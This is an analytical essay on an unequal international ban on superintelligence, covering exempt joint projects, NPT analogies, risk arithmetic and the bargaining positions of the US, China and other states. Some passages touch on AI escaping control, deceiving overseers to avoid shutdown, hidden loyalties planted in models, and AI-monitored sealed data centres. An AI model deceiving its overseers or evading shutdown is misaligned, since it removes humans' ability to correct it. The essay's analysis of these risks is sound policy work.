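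No competitor could wait that long alone, but an exempt project might if everyone else obeyed the ban. William MacAskill's design for Intelsat for AGI relies on this. He argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI was improving very quickly. A monopolist could also develop the less dangerous uses first and would find it easier to protect its models from theft (Forethought).

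The claim that the danger doesn't depend on the builder is therefore too strong. How much the builder matters depends on how hard alignment is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider two ways an American national project could lose control. Alignment might be too hard, or it might be easy but the project might rush and fail anyway. A patient monopolist could avoid the second failure by not rushing. Patience would help with the first only if the project recognised in time that alignment was beyond anyone's present abilities, and stopped.

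An exempt project might not stop. MacAskill accepts that the project's very large training runs would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the later stages. He estimates that the largest run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments that had spent so much would be reluctant to abandon the project. His draft treaty requires two-thirds support for releasing a model and for a general safety policy, but it does not list the start of each training run as a major decision. That is a serious gap if a model can escape control before its release.

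The project would also need to be the only one in the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging Western projects could lead China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the models. If the merged project's purpose was to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to slow down even with a large lead. The merger would also remove rival companies that have the expertise and motive to expose unsafe work. A worldwide ban that included China would avoid much of the race, but the exempt project would still lack that outside scrutiny.

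### One project or five

Nuclear weapons have no goals of their own. The case for limiting them to a few states is that each additional nuclear state adds another government that might decide to use them and another arsenal whose weapons might be stolen or go off by accident. Christopher Ford could defend the NPT's inequality because, on this view, the world is safer with fewer nuclear states. One accidental nuclear explosion would be terrible but would not by itself destroy humanity, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might, even if only one project had ever built one. States that had obeyed the ban would suffer along with the project's owners.

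The nuclear reasoning still applies to misuse. One guarded project leaves terrorists fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. Barnett and Scher accordingly rate the risk of misuse from an American national project as low, but they rate the risk of loss of control as high.

Limiting the number of projects could reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of causing one, independently of the others. With n projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

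| Projects | Chance that none fails | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

Replacing five projects with one exempt project would cut the risk by about three-quarters, but would still leave a 10% risk. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, though that figure covers AI as a whole, not a single project. They consider such a risk unacceptable because the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

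Assuming that projects fail independently favours the exemption. AI companies use similar methods, so they may make the same mistake. If all five projects were certain to succeed or fail together, five would be no more dangerous than one. If instead a shared flaw has a 5% chance of making every project fail, and separate mistakes bring each project's total risk to 10%, the risk that at least one of the five fails is about 27.5%, compared with 41% if their failures were independent.

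The calculation also assumes that all projects are equally cautious. If competition raised each project's risk to 15%, five independent projects would carry a combined risk of about 56%. A monopolist that used its extra time well might reduce its risk to 5%. But if it became careless without rivals watching, its risk might be 20%. That would still be lower than the combined risk of five independent projects at 10% each, but twice the risk of five such projects that shared all the same flaws.

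Another assumption is that one project's safe AI cannot prevent a later project's failure. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If the first safe system could stop all later dangerous ones, the number of projects would matter much less. Expecting it to stop them all is optimistic if attacking is easier than defending, as it may be with engineered diseases.

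The number of risky attempts matters more than the number of organisations. An exempt project that built five increasingly powerful systems, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, would carry the same 41% overall risk as five projects that each built one. It would be safer only if it learned enough from each system to reduce the risk of the next, or stopped before building all five.

The value of an exemption also depends on what would happen without it. One careful project looks attractive if the alternative is five companies racing. Under a total ban, the remaining danger would come from secret projects. If these carried a 5% risk, adding a lawful project with a 10% risk would raise the total to 14.5%. Even if the exemption ended all cheating, the total would be 10%, twice the risk under the total ban. On safety grounds alone, an exemption is therefore easier to defend when a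 total ban would not hold well.

### Who would control a safe superintelligence?

If the exempt project kept control of its superintelligence, the people running it could gain power that no one else could match. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group, or even one person, might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the things they could do with these systems would amount to taking over the world.

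Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first successful project could become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If AI improved very rapidly, the project might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival system. The board could then choose whether to give any power back. This outcome is much less likely if progress is slow or competitors soon catch up.

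A ban would prevent competitors from catching up with an exempt project, making it more likely that the project's controllers would dominate everyone else. The long lead that lets the project work carefully would also help them do this. International ownership would only partly address the risk. Governments inside the project could restrain one another, but a large coalition would have fewer powerful opponents outside it than a single country would, so preventing domination would depend mostly on internal checks.

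The main checks in MacAskill's plan are the divided model weights, the founders' shared power to shut down the data centres, and the two-thirds votes on major decisions.

Dividing the weights would help protect a stored model. It might protect a running model less well, because the data centre needs the weights to run it, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. This matters most for the data centres in the United States, the member with the most power to seize the project.

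Shared shutdown authority could help both against a member that tried to seize the project and against an AI that escaped control. But the shutdown switch has to work, and someone has to realise in time that it is needed. A government that had occupied a data centre might disconnect the switch. A researcher who spoke to Mills expected that AI systems smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a system could keep the leaders from seeing any reason to shut it down.

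Supermajority votes would limit which loyalties developers could build into the AI, to keep it from serving one country or person. This protection works only if developers can reliably give an AI the values they choose, which would require solving much of the alignment problem. Someone could also add a hidden loyalty without permission. According to the 2024 Forethought note, this would probably be easier in a single project, because fewer independent experts could discover it.

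The same note observes that competition limits a company's power regardless of the company's own rules, whereas a single project could change or ignore its internal checks. Letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them would partly address this, but the project could reverse that policy too. The note tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. Writing a little over a year later, MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but concentrated power is one of his main reservations. They disagree partly about whether anyone can design checks that would still constrain the project after it succeeds.

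The checks would also do more to protect the founders from one another than to protect other countries from the founders. *AGI and World Government* argues that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more diversity of values than extending control from the coalition to all eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These are reasons to prefer a democratic coalition to a dictator, but they do not show that the coalition's voters would protect people who could not vote in its elections.

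Forethought therefore recommends reassuring outsiders and making the first rules temporary, as Intelsat's were. But the United States had to compromise over Intelsat because it needed other countries to join the permanent agreement. An AGI project powerful enough to do without outside help might not have to compromise, so the most important limits would have to be in place before it succeeded.

Banning every project would still leave some risk of concentrated power. Barnett and Scher warn that central control over computing could lead to authoritarian rule, although they rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium for a global halt and high for an American national project. Scher and colleagues write that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

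### Ban first, project later

A compromise would be to stop everyone now and allow a joint project only after the parties agreed that it was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed ban. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models would also be needed.

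This meets the safety objection, because nobody would be exempt while control remained unsolved. It also suggests that opponents of an immediate exemption could accept a joint project later. Barnett and Scher ask what conditions would allow a secure, closely monitored project to continue during a moratorium.

The necessary evidence is difficult to get without building more capable systems. A method that works on today's models might fail on a superintelligence, and the first failure could be irreversible. Plan A deals with this by raising the permitted level of AI in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are at about the level of the best human experts. For roughly ten years, these AIs would work on alignment inside sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies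 and countries would watch them and report suspicious behaviour to people.

Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI would be controllable enough for this, or able to solve the problem quickly. The reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen that doubt, because staff already struggle to control models weaker than superintelligence. But these companies are competing, and Plan A assumes that without a race they would have no reason to use training methods that make a model's reasoning unreadable. Nobody has yet tested whether that would be enough.

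A long ban has its own dangers. Astral Codex Ten notes that arms control agreements often collapse, and that better training methods would gradually make secret projects easier. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If these estimates are right, a ban could allow time for a lot of safety research, but keeping it indefinitely would not be safe. Scher and colleagues likewise accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the ban.

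The parties would also have to decide who judges whether the safety conditions hold. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring AI risk. Governments that expected to run the joint project would have an incentive to declare it safe too early, so the decision should also require the consent of states that would not control it.

The NPT promised disarmament but set no deadline, which favoured the states that already had nuclear weapons. If a superintelligence ban exempted nobody at first, having no deadline for starting an exempt project would favour caution, because a fixed date could push the parties to begin before they were ready. They could instead set a date for reviewing the evidence, and keep the ban in force unless they agreed to lift it.

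## Would leading, rival and excluded states accept an unequal AI ban?

Governments would compare an unequal AI ban with the unequal access to AI they already have. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the American government fears that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying companies with American parent companies are exempt. An American company may therefore be able to equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs.

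BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule also formally cancels most of a January 2025 regulation that would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. But the five countries had no vote on the new requirement, and the rule offers them nothing in return.

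Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a fuller arrangement they call "NPT+". A small club of states has the dangerous technology, agrees on how to use it, and keeps others from getting it. The other states receive economic benefits as compensation. The chip rule only restricts access. For Brazil, a treaty with clear conditions and compensation could be an improvement, even if it was still unequal, but it could also look like an attempt to make the American restrictions permanent.

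### Differences from the nuclear bargain

A country could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, which only specialists had to handle. AI is useful throughout the economy, and ordinary people work with it every day. Emery-Xu and colleagues think much depends on whether a country can benefit from AI without having the technology or the inputs needed to build it. If businesses need the same chips that could train a forbidden model, a regime to restrict them will be difficult or impossible to create.

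The value of AI also rises gradually. Even an old, simple nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out, whereas each improvement in AI brings a little more wealth and power. A country that obeyed a compute threshold would therefore give up more wealth and power each time the limit fell.

The best reply is that a ban on superintelligence could leave existing AI in use, and countries could still get far more out of it without anyone training a stronger system. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that a country with cheap access through a foreign company still depends on that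 company.

Another difference is that nobody has superintelligence yet. The NPT recognised arsenals that five states already had and would not have surrendered. An exempt AI project would receive a new privilege, which is harder to defend. Cheating could also matter more, because a state that secretly built superintelligence might be the first to have it. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a tenth nuclear-armed state would upset the balance of power much less than the first did.

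But it also helps that nobody has superintelligence, since no government would have to give it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits on development to be easiest to introduce before one country pulls far ahead. They write that if the United States or China had a large lead, it would be hard to offer that country enough to give up its lead.

Security guarantees would also help an AI ban less than they helped the NPT. Many allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them against the Soviet Union. A similar promise might protect Japan from a Chinese superintelligence, but not from the exempt project, whose owners might include the country that made the promise.

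One answer is that this was also true in 1968. West Germany had no defence against American nuclear weapons and did not think it needed one. This answer works for close allies of the project's owners, though superintelligence might give those owners much more control over an ally's economy and politics than nuclear weapons ever did. Rivals need a different answer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If Fearon is right, Russia and China could still deter the owners of a superintelligence from attacking them. States without nuclear weapons would not have this protection, and some might decide that they needed the bomb after all.

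The hardest problem is enforcing promises to share the benefits later. International agreements usually last because a state that breaks one can expect the others to retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that with very powerful AI, a single breach might make retaliation impossible.

For example, suppose that a successful project would earn 100 a year (in invented units) if it kept everything and 90 if it shared a tenth with other countries. If it stopped sharing, the others would withhold chips, engineers and markets, and its income would fall to 60 from the second year. The project's owners value income 10% less for each year they have to wait for it. The table shows what each choice is worth to them over time.

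| | Keep sharing | Stop sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries can punish the project | 900 | 640 |
| Other countries cannot punish it | 900 | 1,000 |

The project keeps its promise to share as long as it needs other countries. Once its AI can design chips and replace the engineers, it gains more by not sharing. A promise that was sincere when governments signed the treaty could therefore be broken just when it became valuable.

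The owners might still keep their promise, because a tenth would be easy to spare if they had become enormously rich. Progress might also be slow enough for other countries to keep some leverage. And without a ban, the winner of the race would have made no promise at all. These are reasons to accept a weak promise if nothing better is available, but a government with some leverage would want part of the benefit, or some control over the project, before it succeeded.

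### Fear and weak alternatives

Fear of extinction could reduce all these difficulties. If governments believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would lose little by giving it up, just as they lose little by having no smallpox virus. They do not yet share this belief. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and notes that several contrast the present disagreement about AI's dangers with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

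Fear also helps an equal ban more than an unequal one. A government afraid of losing control of superintelligence would have the same reason to oppose the exempt project as any other, unless it trusted that project to be much more careful. Fear would therefore help an exemption most if governments thought that a race would be disastrous but that one patient project would probably be safe.

Most countries also have poor alternatives to accepting a ban. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's computing power for AI, China has 15% and the European Union has 5%. Nearly all other countries would be left behind with or without a ban, so a treaty forbidding them to build superintelligence would take away an option they do not really have. Even a tiny share in an exempt project would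 be worth more to them than no share in a private American or Chinese one.

This argument is persuasive about countries that can only accept or reject the treaty. It is less persuasive about a country that makes an essential machine or could host large data centres, because that country can demand more in return for signing. A government that signs only because it has no alternative may also do little to enforce the treaty.

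### The United States and China

The United States would give up the most under an equal ban, because it is ahead. Abecassis and colleagues put its computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1.08 million H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. Penalties that work on small states would have little effect on a country with so much influence over the chip industry. According to NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, the United States is publicly committed to winning an AI race and has removed the previous administration's regulations to move faster.

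The United States would give up much less if it controlled an exempt project. It would have to accept some vetoes and restrict its own companies, but its rivals would stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that powerful states support non-proliferation more readily than other kinds of control because it strengthens their position.

China would have the opposite view of such a project. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a study for the American research organisation RAND, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They also argue that rivals will not see a similar AI proposal as fair. William MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is open to this objection because the United States would keep a majority of the shares.

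Complaints from China already concern this kind of inequality. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by an expert group at the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, criticises countries that seek an advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". It blames a zero-sum attitude for weakening cooperation on safety and calls for a UN-centred system with equal opportunities to develop AI. The report is not an official text and had a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, but Chinese institutions did most of the writing.

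The Chinese government has also set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and 29 countries founded in Shanghai a year later. President Xi Jinping said it answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its stated aims of making AI beneficial, safe and fair do not commit China to stop developing powerful models. A government that wanted to lead such an organisation would also find it hard to explain why it had accepted a junior place in an American one.

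A ban that stopped both the United States and China would suit China better than one with an exemption. The country that is behind gains more from a halt than the leader does, unless it expects to overtake. China is therefore more likely to accept MIRI's draft treaty, which exempts no project, than Intelsat for AGI. Easier access to chips would be an obvious thing to offer China in return for joining, but the United States would be reluctant to offer it because the chips would help China catch up faster if the treaty collapsed.

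The two governments could also exempt themselves and forbid everyone else. This would be closest to the nuclear precedent and probably the easiest unequal ban for them to accept, but it would leave the two most capable developers racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation could be enough if developers eventually had little to gain from taking further risks. If that gain never shrank, having fewer competitors would only postpone a disaster.

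One joint project would avoid that race. Researchers have begun to explore training runs that could start only if several governments supplied a digital key. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's system than to their own networks, which is a reason to put the joint project on neutral ground.

Neither government has come close to any of this. Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from people in the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders had decided to use "super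 intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests. It covers AI's risks and benefits, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also describes an arrangement for communicating about AI incidents.

China's account of the visit was cautious too. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi said the two sides could continue talking and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Preventing misuse by others is the easiest goal for two leading powers to share, because neither has to give up anything it wants to build. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi again in November may go further, but neither government has published enough detail to tell.

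### Countries that supply the chip industry

The leading powers need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan to make chips. Under a ban, these five would give up sales to excluded countries. If an exempt project succeeded, they might also lose their importance, because its AI might find other ways to make chips. Their bargaining position is therefore strongest before the project starts.

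American pressure limits how far countries in the chip supply chain can use their leverage. Chip companies depend on American design software, which has allowed the United States to restrict their sales without a treaty. Most of these countries also rely on American military protection, as West Germany did when it signed the NPT. Taiwan is in the most difficult position. It makes a very large share of advanced chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as highly vulnerable to the leading powers. If a treaty excluded Taiwan so that China would join, Taiwan would be expected to support a regime in which it had no vote but its main adversary did.

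Companies in these countries would also press for exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that export controls tend to weaken when the danger seems to have passed. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the strict committee that had controlled Western exports to the Soviet bloc. A successful AI ban could weaken in the same way, since years without an accident would make the lost sales harder to justify.

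Countries with strong research and industry but no leading AI company could also build advanced AI together. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and argue that they must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the owners could take their data, reduce the service or withhold the best versions. If they use less AI to avoid this, they will fall behind economically and militarily.

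The proposed solution is a multinational partnership that would pool chips, researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The European Union plans to have five computing centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The costs would be high. The memo projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion.

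An unequal ban might forbid this partnership before it got started, so the partnership's supporters would want compensation for the project they hoped to build as well as for the AI they already had. They may be too optimistic about the project, because even the memo says these countries cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term. The partnership is also only an expert proposal, and the 22 governments that joined Finland and Norway in calling for human control of AI have not announced such a project. It could still become a useful threat in negotiations even if nobody completed it. MacAskill's plan would make five or six of these countries founders, which would probably satisfy them, but it would leave out France, a nuclear power with its own AI industry.

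### India, Brazil and other large countries

India and Brazil have large populations, ambitious technology industries and no leading developer of AI. If they accepted a ban, they would give up less current capability than China but perhaps as much future influence. Both objected to the NPT in 1968 for similar reasons.

India might have a stronger objection to an AI ban if China helped to run it. In 1967 it complained that its restraint had left it worse off than China, which had tested a bomb. An AI treaty with an American and Chinese council would again place China above India, even though this time China would not already have built the banned technology. India's later exemption from the rules on nuclear trade also suggests that a state can benefit from refusing to join.

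A small payment, such as its share of the profits under MacAskill's plan, would probably not change India's mind. A founder's seat would be a more serious offer, but the existing founders would lose some control, and Pakistan, Indonesia or Brazil might then ask for a seat too. The alternative is to leave India out and deny it chips, but the United States has relaxed its rules for India before and could do so again. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect powerful states to overlook violations by their friends.

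Brazil is less threatened by its neighbours, so it should be easier to persuade with access to technology. The American chip rule has given it a new grievance about that access. Brazil is also a founding member of China's new organisation, as are Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Membership gives these governments another place to seek help if the West offers poor terms, though it does not mean that they support China on a superintelligence ban.

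Gomes argues that restricting access can also defeat its own purpose. Companies that cannot get chips or models lawfully will turn to smugglers, unsupervised copies or suppliers outside Western regulation. In one American case, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The argument applies best to harsh restrictions that leave no lawful alternative. Gomes accepts that monitored and subsidised access would keep more users visible to inspectors, although determined cheats would still go elsewhere.

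### Small states

Most small states would give up almost nothing they could otherwise have had. Only 39 countries host data centres of the major public cloud services, and only 30 of these offer AI chips, according to research that Gomes cites. A country without such data centres resembles Tunisia, which was too poor to build a bomb when it signed the NPT. The ban would protect such a country if it thinks superintelligence is dangerous, and it may join even if it doesn't, to get cheap access to AI.

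An AI ban would also have more than one possible sponsor. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years, and Ethiopia and Cameroon helped to found its AI organisation. If the United States and China backed the same ban, small states would have little choice but to join. If they disagreed, each might offer technology to win votes. Those offers would make it easier to persuade states to comply, but the disagreement would make compliance harder to enforce.

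Small states may accept having little influence over chip technology more readily than foreign control of their future. At the founding of China's organisation, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate before trusting richer ones with a monopoly. These countries might sign anyway but refuse stricter rules later, as some NPT members have.

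A few small states matter more than their size suggests. Singapore, for example, has the data centres and financial services that a developer evading the ban would want. Such a state could ask for a better deal than its neighbours, much as South Korea did in return for giving up plutonium separation. The reward would have to compete with what a secret project might pay.

### When could the great powers agree?

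Small states' consent would not be enough if the United States or China refused. Emery-Xu and colleagues could find no clear case in which major powers agreed to hold back an important new weapon without a substitute for it. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case, because British analysts thought biological weapons added little to "the megaton bomb" and the treaty had no inspections. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences when the defences did not work well, and left it when they began to seem useful.

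The naval treaty of 1922 is probably the closest counterexample. It limited the battle fleets of five powers, but it capped the numbers of an existing weapon and lasted less than fifteen years. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to stop before they had built the weapon. The lack of a precedent does not prove this impossible, but the NPT is poor evidence that they would do it, because it left the superpowers free to continue building nuclear weapons.

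According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT succeeded after the Baruch Plan had failed because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a shared idea of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

The superpowers became mutually vulnerable after both had built large nuclear arsenals, which seems to conflict with the advice to agree before anyone gets ahead. Waiting until both sides had superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the ban. The nuclear precedent and the advice are compatible if agreement depends on neither side expecting to win. In the 1960s each superpower knew that it could not escape retaliation. Before superintelligence exists, uncertainty about who would win, or fear that nobody could control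 the winner's system, might have the same effect.

Hatz describes another possible source of mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. The threat could give the leading power a reason to negotiate before anyone had superintelligence. But deterrence would work only if rivals could find the project and disable it in time, and frequent sabotage could start a war.

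American and Chinese officials would need to discuss what each side would regard as a dangerous advance and how it would respond. The new dialogue and incident channel could help. If the American lead kept growing, it would hinder these talks, because a government that expects to win soon has less reason to bargain. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to tell whether limited proliferation, strict limits on everyone or an international monopoly is most feasible.

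### The terms most likely to win acceptance

Guaranteed access to AI would matter to almost every excluded country, because businesses and public services everywhere use it. Access over the internet would be the easiest to promise, but the project's owners could cut it off during a dispute. Access would be more secure if countries could run approved models on chips in their own territory and a neutral body held a reserve, as the IAEA does with nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan.

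Local copies carry their own risk, because their safeguards can be removed. Gomes cites a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. A reasonable compromise would give countries copies of the less dangerous models and keep the more dangerous ones in monitored data centres run by more than one supplier. No single government could then withhold every model, though countries would still not be fully independent.

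Votes would matter most to countries that could not rely on a security guarantee against the project. The votes worth having are those on starting large training runs, changing the compute threshold and choosing the loyalties built into the AI. Japan or India would gain little from a vote on how to divide the profits if it had no say over the next training run. Some countries would need a joint veto and a physical means to enforce it, such as a key without which training could not begin. Each extra veto would slow decisions, but this would matter less for a project meant to be cautious than for a company in a race.

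Since no country has superintelligence yet, the treaty could also offer a route to membership instead of a fixed list of members. The NPT reserved privileged status for countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, so India could never qualify. An AI treaty could admit any country that accepted inspections, controlled its chips and paid a fair share of the costs. This would give India and Brazil a reason to comply while they waited to join. Voting shares should also change over time, since Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that institutions usually reflect the balance of power at their creation and lose acceptance as it shifts. Existing members would have to admit qualified applicants even when they disliked them, or the route would soon look like another broken promise.

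The exempt project would need stricter inspection than anyone else. Under the NPT, inspectors concentrate on the states without weapons, because those are the ones that might break the ban. But an exempt superintelligence project might itself cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent, or seize power. Inspectors from countries that don't lead the project would therefore need to see its training runs and safety tests, much as WHO teams inspect both smallpox repositories. Emery-Xu and colleagues also propose a cruder safeguard, building the project's data centres where any major power could destroy them. This would reassure major powers such as China more than countries such as Brazil, and it wouldn't protect anyone once a copy of the model had left the site.

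An expiry date could give excluded countries leverage that a promise to share later would not. Only the exemption should expire, leaving the ban in force, so that a failed renewal vote would stop the project instead of starting a race. The expiry would also need to come early. MacAskill's draft could delay the permanent agreement until five years after AGI arrived, when the project might no longer need anyone's consent. If the exemption instead lapsed before each major increase in capability unless countries outside the project's leadership agreed to renew it, the owners would have to seek those countries' consent while they could still refuse.
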